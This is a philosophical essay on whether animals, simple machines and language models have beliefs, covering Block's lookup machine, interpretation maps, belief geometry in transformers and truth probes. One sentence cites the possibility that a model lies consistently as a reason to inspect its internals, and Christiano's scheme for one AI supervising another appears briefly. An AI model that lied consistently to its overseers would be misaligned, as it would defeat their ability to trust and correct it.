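If some animals do have beliefs, it is puzzling that nobody can say exactly what they are. Stich attributed this to the difference between an animal's other beliefs and ours. Jacob Beck, in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), argues that the best explanation is a difference in format. An animal's thought may have a definite content that no sentence captures, because the thought is not structured like a sentence. Similarly, a map can show a definite shape for a coastline that no sentence could describe exactly.

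Many animals have a sense of number that seems to represent how many things there are by the size of some internal quantity, much as the height of a column of mercury represents temperature. How well an animal can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio, so a pigeon that can only just tell 10 seeds from 15 can only just tell 20 from 30, and can't tell 20 from 21 at all. If we say that the pigeon believes there are 20 seeds, we make its thought too exact. "About 20" is no better, because it relies on the exact number 20, which the pigeon can't represent.

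People also have this sense of number. They can often see which of two crowds is bigger without counting, but they can't put exactly what they see into words. In a passage that Starzak and Newen quote, Beck concludes that this indeterminacy is found in people as well as animals.

If Beck is right, animal psychologists can do more than Stich allowed. They can measure the ratio at which a pigeon starts to confuse two numbers, and so describe its thought precisely without looking for a sentence that it believes. This works for number because the pattern of mistakes reveals how the pigeon represents it. Nobody has comparable evidence about how Fido represents a bone, and the problem there may still be that he knows so little about bones.

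## Why look inside a system if its behaviour is known?

Christopher Adams could tell which rats were pressing a lever out of habit without looking inside them, because those rats kept pressing after he had made them averse to the pellets it had delivered. Suppose instead that two systems behaved alike in every situation anyone could put them in. Philosophers disagree about whether one could still have beliefs while the other had none.

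### What the interpreter may look at

Davidson's interpreter observes what speakers do, what they hold true and what is happening around them, but never looks inside them. David Lewis removed this restriction in 1974, in a reply to Davidson. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked how we could work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. As Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, the physical facts include Karl's environment, his ancestry and what he would have done in other circumstances.

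Lewis thought that everyday psychology describes a network of causes, and that beliefs and desires are whatever inner states play the roles it describes. He did not expect them to be sentences written in Karl's brain. For example, seeing rain puts people into a state that makes them pick up an umbrella if they want to stay dry, and believing that it's raining is roughly being in that state. (Lewis preferred to interpret Karl's beliefs and desires all at once, because everyday psychology includes little about how they divide up.) He compared the contents of beliefs to the numbers we use for temperatures. Numbers are related to one another much as temperatures are, so we can use them to keep track of temperatures, even though warm air doesn't contain the number 20. In the same way, we use propositions to keep track of what causes a person's inner states and what those states cause.

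Lewis later decided that the physical facts about Karl alone were not quite enough to determine what he believes. His 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* describes a model of calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one faulty calculator, that state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis thought we should still say that the number is in register 17, because that state normally stores it there in calculators of this model. Karl might likewise believe that he is a fool, although nothing in his own case suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in most people.

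Chalmers adds a third version of the task for computers. The interpreter starts from the computational facts, which for a neural network are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. She also gets the relevant facts about the network's environment, in case content depends partly on environment, as externalists hold. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his version, because nobody knows that much about a brain. The computational version is more practical, because researchers can record everything a network computes and run it again with changes.

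### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles at work in most theories of what an inner state represents. One concerns information, which involves what causes the state, and the other concerns use, which involves the state's effects. In the chick's case, a hawk activates the alarm cells, which make the chick dash for cover. Neander and Millikan disagreed about the frog partly because Neander focused on the causes of its signal and Millikan on the effects.

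Researchers can apply both principles to a neural network. If one unit is active whenever the input contains a cat, that is upstream evidence that the unit represents cats. If the model starts talking about cats when researchers turn up the unit's activity, that is downstream evidence. Neither kind of evidence is sufficient alone. A unit's activity can vary with cats even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Upstream evidence also works better for perception than for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Downstream evidence works better than upstream evidence for abstract concepts, but it is often compatible with several different contents.

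Finding a concept in a model isn't enough to identify a belief. If a researcher discovers that *kill* and *humans* are both active, she doesn't know whether the model is representing killing humans or not killing them. Even if she can identify the whole proposition, it could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. The log would have to record only the judgements that are active at the time, or the most important ones. Ideally it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

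### The lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that how a system produces its behaviour matters even if we know everything it would do. His target was the view that being intelligent is having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. ("Intelligent" here means capable of thought, and has nothing to do with being clever.)

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

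1. Someone types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
2. The person answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.
3. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to Jones, a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without needing to know any strategy. We stop thinking of him as a genius when we learn how he does it. Block took this to show that intelligence, as we ordinarily understand it, depends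 partly on how a performance is produced.

The argument also applies to behaviour other than conversation. An intelligent creature's eyes could work like a film camera, sending its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could in principle store a response to each one and build a robot that acts sensibly without thinking.

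Block's argument is about thought in general, but it also applies to belief. The machine will say that the last bus goes at 11:00, warn a guest to leave by 10:40, and express surprise when told of a midnight bus. Yet the only thing inside it that changes is its record of the conversation.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. One apparent sign is that a machine whose programmers finished last year can't discuss this morning's news. But Block had already answered that the programmers could imitate someone who has spent 25 years on a desert island, who wouldn't know the news but could still think.

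### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to credit simple machines with beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

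McCarthy wrote B(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. The sentence belongs to our language, and the machine need not contain anything like it. He saw no way to define B once and for all, so he listed what makes one choice of B better than another. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly as new information comes in. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for as much of its behaviour as possible. There should also be no more of them than necessary, so we attribute none to a stone.

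McCarthy attributed three possible beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room be OK. He conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he chose the example partly as a provocation. But they did help when the upstairs of his house overheated. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was. Both thermostats turned out to be right, and the fault was a stuck valve.

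Although McCarthy's method assigns beliefs to internal states, it doesn't exclude Block's machine, because the machine's state is its record of the conversation so far. We can assign to each possible record the beliefs that Aunt Bertha would have at that point. These beliefs will be about as consistent, and explain the replies about as well, as they would for Aunt Bertha herself. To exclude the machine, an interpreter has to say something about what kind of internal process a believer needs.

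### The case for staying on the surface

Daniel Dennett thought that we need not look inside a system to attribute beliefs to it. From 1971 onwards he distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. We can calculate from its physics, work out from its design what the program does next, or take what he called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and expecting it to make a good move. Only the intentional stance is practical for someone playing against a strong program. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way is a believer, and that being a believer requires nothing more.

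Dennett also argued that attributing beliefs captures patterns that the other methods miss. Someone who predicted Ruth's evening particle by particle would get her departure right, but wouldn't see that she would have left at the same time if she had learned about the last bus from a friend instead of a timetable, because she would have held the same belief.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls views of this kind superficialist. On these views, whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on relatively observable facts near the surface, not on its deeper architecture. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts presumably have something in their brains that makes them outgoing, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act and feel in certain ways.

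Schwitzgebel also asks why we care what people believe. Suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan, who acts and feels just as she does but has a very different internal architecture, only "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what they have in common, since that is our reason not to buy either of them dungarees. That word would be more useful than separate words for Trina's state and Jordan's, and Schwitzgebel suggests that "believe" has been that word all along.

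In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider what follows for language models if interpretationism is true. On their version of interpretationism, a system has beliefs if and only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is accurate, covers a wide range of circumstances, and makes predictions that are easy to work out. "The apple falls because it wants to reach the ground" is a bad explanation because we can't tell in advance when the apple will want to.

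Attributing beliefs is much more useful for language models than for apples. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation of these answers in terms of the model's weights would be accurate but almost impossible to use. We can predict most of them by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it is useful, because we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. The attribution would stop being useful if the model contradicted itself whenever anyone asked about Lu.

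Lederman and Mahowald find further evidence in new names. A library only passes on what people have written, so a photocopy of "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare because the original did. But when a model was asked for a story that gave a historical figure a new name, it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", a name no earlier text had used for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. So either the model had such an intention, the name doesn't refer to anyone, or the theory needs changing.

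Smolin and Wilder have since tested how widely such predictions apply. They fitted their model of belief to two of their three kinds of decision, such as instructions and bets, and predicted the third. They also fitted it to two subjects and predicted decisions about the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable language models, typically accounting for about 60% to 80% of the variation, but not for weaker ones. This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models is useful, and on Dennett's view the attribution needs no further justification.

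### Is the lookup machine too far-fetched?

The obvious objection to Block is that nobody could build his machine, and he worked out why himself. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replied that this doesn't matter. If being intelligent simply *is* having a certain capacity, then nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent, so one conceivable exception refutes the claim. That is a fair reply to any account of what belief consists in. Superficialists also have little reason to object to far-fetched examples, since some of their views imply that a figure made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer. Schwitzgebel, who notes this implication, agrees that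 it is enough for the case to be conceivable.

Lederman and Mahowald's criteria don't exclude Block's machine either. They exclude ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked its replies by looking for key words, because knowing how ELIZA works predicts its blunders better than attributing beliefs to it does. But Block's machine doesn't make blunders. Nobody could use its 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations to predict what it will say, while "it believes what Aunt Bertha believes" is easy to use and nearly always right. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, or can add that a believer must not work by searching a list that grows exponentially. Block pointed out that this condition concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

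The size of the machine matters much more if behaviour is only *evidence* of belief. No real system could get through an hour of unrestricted conversation by looking up whole replies, so one that succeeds must be doing something else. The impossibility of Block's machine therefore makes long and varied conversations better evidence. It doesn't make short tests better evidence, because a table with a thousand rows is enough to pass a fixed test of a thousand questions, and a language model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

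### Is it unfair to other minds?

Superficialists also object that looking inside favours creatures built like us. Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, and would never buy a pair except as a joke. Most of us would still say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

Block agreed about such cases. In his own example, we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and write for their journals, then discover that they process information quite differently from us. He said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that they aren't intelligent. His argument excludes only one way of producing behaviour. The charge of unfairness applies to a theory that requires human brain cells or a particular human arrangement of memory, but Block required neither.

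Block couldn't say what a believer needs inside. He wrote only that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing. Starzak and Newen's conditions for belief in animals, applied to inner states, suggest an answer. The alien, whatever it is made of, could have states that combine with different desires, change in response to evidence, and have parts it can rearrange. Block's machine has only complete conversations, which it never takes apart.

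Schwitzgebel's position is less superficial than its name suggests, because he counts conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised or silently agreeing, among the surface facts. These are among the hardest facts to establish about a machine, and he expects researchers to disagree about them for a long time. He therefore introduces a second notion, belief*, which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that *p* if, among other things, it consistently says that *p* when asked, relies on *p* when that matters to another answer, and rarely denies it. In March 2025 he judged that models met this standard for Paris being the capital of France, but not for everything they said. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, then concluded in the same answer that it was cobalt. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk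 to Language Models*, similarly speaks of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system with beliefs. Both terms are useful for describing what a model will do, but they also apply to Block's machine.

Even someone who accepts superficialism has a practical reason to look inside. The dispositions that make up a belief include what a system would do in situations nobody has tried, and observers see only a sample of its behaviour. Suppose two hospital robots fetch pills from the second drawer every day. One stores the pills' location and updates it when someone says they have moved, while the other always goes to the second drawer. A superficialist will say that only the first has anything like a belief about the pills, although the robots have behaved identically so far. An engineer can distinguish them by telling both that the pills are now in the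 third drawer, or by reading their programs. If two systems would behave differently only in an emergency that nobody can safely stage, she may have to rely on their programs.

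## Can beliefs be calculated from a system's states and its environment?

A robot's program contains states and rules for moving between them, but nothing labelled as a belief. Lewis held that the roles of a system's states determine what it believes, but he gave no method for working out those beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) supply one in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, for machines simple enough to describe completely. Their method uses an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of some environment. The map is valid only if these probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires when the machine changes state.

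### A stuck valve

Suppose a heating valve like the one in McCarthy's house is either stuck or free. From one hour to the next it has a 0.9 chance of staying as it was. Every hour a sensor reports "stuck" or "free", and it is right 80% of the time. Someone who can see only the reports, and starts with a credence of 0.5 that the valve is stuck, should reason like this:

1. The sensor reports "stuck". The chance that the valve is stuck and the sensor says so is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance that it is free and the sensor is wrong is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The credence that it is stuck rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.
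2. An hour passes, in which the valve may have changed. The credence falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The sensor reports "stuck" again. The credence rises to (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92.

If the second report had been "free", the credence would have dropped to about 0.42.

Suppose a box on the wall receives the same reports, and its only internal state is a voltage. It starts at 3 volts, goes to 7 after the first "stuck" and to 4 after the second. We can map 3 volts to a credence of 0.5, 7 volts to 0.8 and 4 volts to 0.92. Under this map, the box has the same beliefs as the careful reasoner. The voltages don't have to rise and fall with the credences, and letters or patterns of switches would also work.

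The map has to work for every sequence of reports, however. A "free" report at 7 volts must take the box to a voltage that the map assigns 0.42, and so on. In general, if the box is in state *y*, receives the report *s* and can move to state *y*′, the map must satisfy

credence in *h* at *y*′ = P(*h* and *s*, given *y*) / P(*s*, given *y*)

where *h* is a hidden state of the valve at the time of the report, and the probabilities on the right come from the credences at *y* and the assumed behaviour of valve and sensor. (If the box gave the report no chance at all of occurring, Bayes' rule doesn't apply and any new credence is allowed.) Some boxes fail. If the second "stuck" took the box back to 3 volts, 3 volts would have to stand for both 0.5 and 0.92, and no code could give the box these beliefs.

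The test is very strict. Each consecutive "stuck" report raises the credence towards a limit of about 0.96 that it never reaches, so each report requires a new state. A box that rounds its credences to two decimal places therefore fails, even though it tracks the valve well enough for any practical purpose.

A little randomness causes an even bigger problem for the definition. If a box could end up at any of its voltages after any report, all those voltages would have to stand for the same credence, because Bayes' rule allows only one credence after a given report. The box's credence could then never change. One chance in a billion is enough to cause this, because the definition depends only on which changes are possible, not on how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues expect similar definitions to exist for approximate reasoning, and real brains and computers would certainly need one.

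### What the box's beliefs are about

The definition mentions the box's states and inputs but not the actual valve. This makes it easy to explain error, which Dretske found hard to do. If someone moves the box to a house where the sensor is no better than a coin toss, the box will have the same credences after the same reports, and those credences will be consistent but wrong.

The drawback is that the mathematics doesn't connect the box to valves. The same numbers would also describe a belief about whether a lodger is at home, if he had a 0.9 chance each hour of staying where he is and a doorbell camera were right 80% of the time. To establish that the box's beliefs are about the valve, an observer has to look at what the sensor is attached to or what the box is for.

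Even the probabilities we attribute to a system may depend on which interpretation we choose. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts heads and tails, which we can interpret as estimating a coin's bias. A simpler machine stores only the difference between the two counts, and we can interpret it as working out which of two particular coins somebody is tossing. The first machine's counts also determine this difference, so both interpretations are legitimate for it. Suppose it has counted three heads and one tail. If we interpret it as starting with every possible bias equally likely, it now gives the next toss a 0.67 chance of heads. If we interpret it as starting with even odds between a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time, it gives a 0.76 chance.

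*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes that the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. The coin counter shows that a machine's internal workings don't determine a single map, but something else might. In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues mention the designer's intention and evolution as candidates. Relying on these would make the system's niche relevant again, as it is in teleosemantics. Engineering gives another reason not to regard the maps as mere inventions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects them to a result in control theory, which says roughly that a controller can reliably cancel out a disturbance only if it contains a model of what produces the disturbance.

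### Adding goals

A box that only updates its credences does nothing with them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting without being able to see the whole situation. It specifies how hidden states change, how actions affect them, what the agent observes, and how much reward each action brings in each hidden state. Biehl and Virgo count a machine as having certain beliefs and a certain goal if it passes two tests:

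- Its states have a valid interpretation map.
- In every state, its output is the action that would bring the most reward in the long run, given the credences that the map assigns to that state.

Suppose our box can call an engineer for £90, and that a stuck valve wastes £100 of fuel an hour. If only the coming hour matters, the box should call when its credence that the valve is stuck is above 0.9. A box that waits at 0.8 and calls at 0.92 is then acting rationally given its credences. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine doesn't have to receive any. To prove that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo constructed one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a credence, and it switches actions at 0.1188.

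Goals constrain the interpretation, because an attribution now has to account for what the machine does as well as how its states change. But they also bring back the problem with Ruth and the bus, where different combinations of belief and desire fitted the same behaviour. If the box took its sensor to be right only 70% of the time, its credences after the two reports would be 0.7 and about 0.82. With those credences and an engineer who charges £75, it would still wait after the first report and call after the second.

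### An attribution that fits anything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that, in a framework based on behaviour alone, tests like these do not single out a select group of systems. They assume that an observer knows how a system would respond, perhaps at random, to any sequence of inputs. The observer then attributes to the system an imagined environment that includes a condition for success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, even if the real environment is nothing like it.

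The theorem shows that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. It also shows that a system has an attribution that makes its actual behaviour the *only* best behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same inputs.

The proof for deterministic systems attributes to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it does, and that any deviation will make success permanently impossible. On this account, a stone lies still because it believes that moving would make success impossible. For a system that behaves at random, we can choose a goal that nothing it does will affect, so that all behaviour is equally good. Random behaviour can't be the only best behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each have done as well.

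More plausible attributions can conflict too. Suppose a woman has posted a spare key to a friend and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it has arrived. She only wants the friend to have a key. She starts cutting another, because nothing she does now matters if the first one arrived. An observer could say that she is certain the first key was lost, or that she thinks it probably arrived but would gain nothing from the friend having a second. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of attribution are generally available. The first requires an odd form of updating that they call value-laden filtering, in which the system takes it as known that it has not yet succeeded, even when it can't observe whether it has. The second requires only ordinary Bayesian updating.

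*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies this worry to Chalmers's proposal for a running log of an AI system's attitudes. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint, the log will record the interpreter's choices as well as facts about the system. Quine's linguist had the same problem deciding whether a word referred to rabbits or rabbit parts, but here anyone can write down the rival interpretations and check that each satisfies the constraints.

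The obvious response is to add constraints. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the right constraints will come from bounded rationality, which means judging a system against the best that something with its memory and computing power could do. They have only begun this work, and their framework doesn't yet rank the permissible attributions.

A preference for simplicity would rule out attributing a terror of moving to a stone. An observer who states what a system believes it must do at every moment has to write out its entire behaviour, so the attribution is no shorter than a plain description and predicts nothing more. McCarthy's rule against attributing more beliefs than necessary already expresses a similar preference. An observer can also fix part of the attribution by requiring that the imagined environment be the real one, or by setting the goal herself.

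Neither constraint guarantees a unique answer. Simplicity depends on the language used for the description. But the trivial attributions are easy to recognise, so they are a poor reason to give up on attributing beliefs. The harder cases are those with two sensible attributions, such as the woman and her key.

### Belief geometry in transformers

An interpretation map is harder to dismiss as an invention if someone predicts it before looking inside the system. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues made such a prediction for small versions of the transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. They generated strings of the letters A, B and C from Mess3, a process with three hidden states, and trained a transformer to predict the next letter without showing it the hidden states.

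Someone who knew how Mess3 works and read its letters would have a credence in each of the three hidden states. These credences add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one state. Shai and colleagues calculated the point for every possible string, using the same kind of updating as in the valve example. Together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

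They then looked for this fractal in the 64 activations of the network's last layer, using only a linear map, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results and a constant. The best such map reproduced the fractal closely, even when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which string went with which point, the best map put everything in the middle of the triangle. This control matters because an unrestricted codebook could have matched any activations to any beliefs, which a linear map with fewer than 200 adjustable numbers can't do.

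The network might have been representing only its predictions for the next letter, which for Mess3 have the same geometry as the beliefs. A second process separates the two. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states inside the network with the distances between the beliefs themselves. The fit, measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.95. For the next-bit predictions it was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept apart beliefs that made no immediate difference to its output. This is useful to it, since two beliefs that agree about the next bit may disagree about a later one. (The pattern appeared only when they combined the activations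 of all the layers.)

These processes had three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used the pattern to update its beliefs. A mild form of indeterminacy also returns, because infinitely many hidden processes could have produced the same strings. They expect a network to represent the beliefs that go with the smallest of these processes, which is a principled choice, but the strings don't require it. Failing to find a linear map wouldn't show that a network lacks such beliefs, because someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

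Later work has explained some of the mechanism. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces departures from the ideal pattern to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines cases with several hidden factors. With five factors that each have three possible values, a single belief about all of them takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10. The networks ended up with the ten-dimensional arrangement. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that influence one another.

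Full-sized language models do something similar with processes that are new to them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them designed by the team, without further training. Linear maps recovered the correct credences from the activations, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The models predicted about as well as before when the team overwrote the part of the activations that carried the belief with the correct belief, but much worse when the team substituted an unrelated one. The models were evidently using what the map picked out, which is downstream evidence that the 2024 experiment lacked.

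Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. He had a language model write English while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, and the active direction moved from neighbour to neighbour around a ring. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the hidden direction with an R² of only 0.49. A comparison network, trained on text in which the direction changed at random, scored 0.41, so learning the ring added little. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in a large model reading natural text. Features that cover different parts of the same range can produce a similar shape, and only one candidate had support from both prediction and intervention.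 The evidence is therefore very good for artificial processes but limited for natural language.

### A world model recovered from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid the trade-off between beliefs and desires by setting the agent's goals themselves. They consider an agent that accepts any goal from a large set and pursues it competently. Some goals have several stages, and some offer a choice between two alternatives.

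Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a gate, and we want to know how often. We tell the robot to start by choosing one of two tasks: pull the lever 50 times and have the gate open on more than 20 pulls, or do the same and have it open on 20 or fewer. A competent robot will choose the task more likely to succeed. By moving the dividing line from 20 to 21, 22 and so on, we can find where its choice changes and estimate how often the lever works, without the robot having to state a probability.

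Richens and colleagues proved that this type of questioning recovers a model of how the whole environment responds to the agent's actions. If *P* is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For *P* = 0.5 and an agent with no shortfall, goals of 51 stages determine the probability to within 0.1, and goals of 5,001 stages to within 0.01. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing in this way, because it can choose perfectly without information that would pin the probabilities down.

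An experiment tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

One can always invent a goal that makes a fixed routine look rational, as when we explain a stone's stillness by saying that it fears moving. That is much harder here, because someone else keeps changing the goal and the agent keeps succeeding. For a similar reason, Adams changed what his rats wanted.

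The method recovers how the environment really works, which isn't quite the same as what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues get closer to belief by assuming that the agent does well according to its own model instead of in reality. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, including its errors. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. They note that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or what it knows. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which would exclude the valve. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the complete state.

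### Living with many attributions

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to use belief attributions without deciding which attribution is correct. He wanted to know when people could rely on one AI system, A, to supervise another computation, C. The danger is that C might have derived something that A hasn't.

A's beliefs are simply its answers to questions. For C, Christiano allowed any reasonable method. We might read a chess program as trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position, or read it as imitating human players and infer what it believes about them. If a program prints 1 when given the number 97, and would have printed 0 if 97 were not prime, we might say that it believes 97 is prime. Christiano called A "ascription universal" if it is better informed than C on *every* reasonable attribution, for any C. (A may use somewhat more computing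 power than C does.)

He defined "better informed" from the point of view of a person who hears both opinions. Suppose A gives a 0.7 chance that a photograph shows a dog, and C, under some attribution of beliefs, gives 0.9. If A is better informed, that person should settle on 0.7 even after learning about the 0.9. Trivial attributions, such as beliefs assigned to a stone, cause no problem for this definition because nobody would revise an opinion in light of them.

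The weak point, as Christiano acknowledged, is the word "reasonable". He required that the method of attributing beliefs not do the difficult computation itself. Otherwise, one could apply a "code" that solves chess problems to a pocket calculator and conclude that the calculator believes White can force mate. The transformer experiments allow only linear maps for the same reason, but nobody has a general definition of how much computation a code may do.

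### Traces that nobody uses

It would be simpler to do without codes and measure how much a system's state reveals about the world. Mutual information measures this without requiring an interpreter to decide what any state means. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, finding it takes three yes-or-no questions. If a computer's memory records the place, reading the memory answers all three, so the memory and the object's location share three bits of mutual information.

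The AI safety researcher Alex Flint argued in 2021 that sharing information with the environment is not enough for knowledge. He imagined a computer that uses a camera to find an object and then stores the object's location. The light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's metal case, where it moves electrons and leaves tiny traces that depend on where the object is. In principle, the case could share as much information with the object's position as the computer's memory does, yet the case doesn't know where the object is.

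One reply is that the traces in the case are fragile. A slightly less precise measurement or a little stray light would be enough to lose them, while the memory would survive both. But a sheet of photographic film in the corner of the container could hold a clear and lasting image of the object without knowing anything. Flint's own explanation was that mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful and accessible. If the memory controls where a robot arm in the container goes, changing the memory will send the arm to the wrong place, but scratching the case or swapping the film won't affect it.

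## What has been found inside language models that looks like belief?

Researchers can put a language model through the same test as Flint's computer, because they can overwrite any of its activations and see whether its answers change. First they need a candidate to overwrite. Nothing inside a network is labelled "true" or "false", and a state that separates true sentences from false ones could still fall well short of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for calling such a state belief-like:

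- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should know about, the state mostly marks truths as true and falsehoods as false.
- Coherence: the state respects logic and survives rewording. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite for "The cup is not to the right of the dog".
- Uniformity: the same state, read in the same way, works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
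- Use: the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

All four are matters of degree. Accuracy is related to the principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumed that a speaker was right about rabbits in plain view, just as Herrmann and Levinstein assume that a large model is right about which country Paris is in. They include uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth one way for cities and another for numbers would still have beliefs of a sort, but researchers who learned how it tracked truth about cities couldn't use that to find out what it believed about anything else.

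One reason given in 2024 for needing to look inside models was that they did so little. A model can't collect its winnings on a bet, and models then made no long-term plans. That reason has since weakened, as Smolin and Wilder's work on decisions shows, but the possibility that a model lies consistently is still a good reason to look inside.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately from the model. Building one to detect truth takes four steps:

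1. Collect sentences and label each one true or false.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer. Researchers usually take them at the last token, where attention can draw on the whole sentence.
3. Find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum comes out high for true sentences and low for false ones.
4. Try the probe on new sentences.

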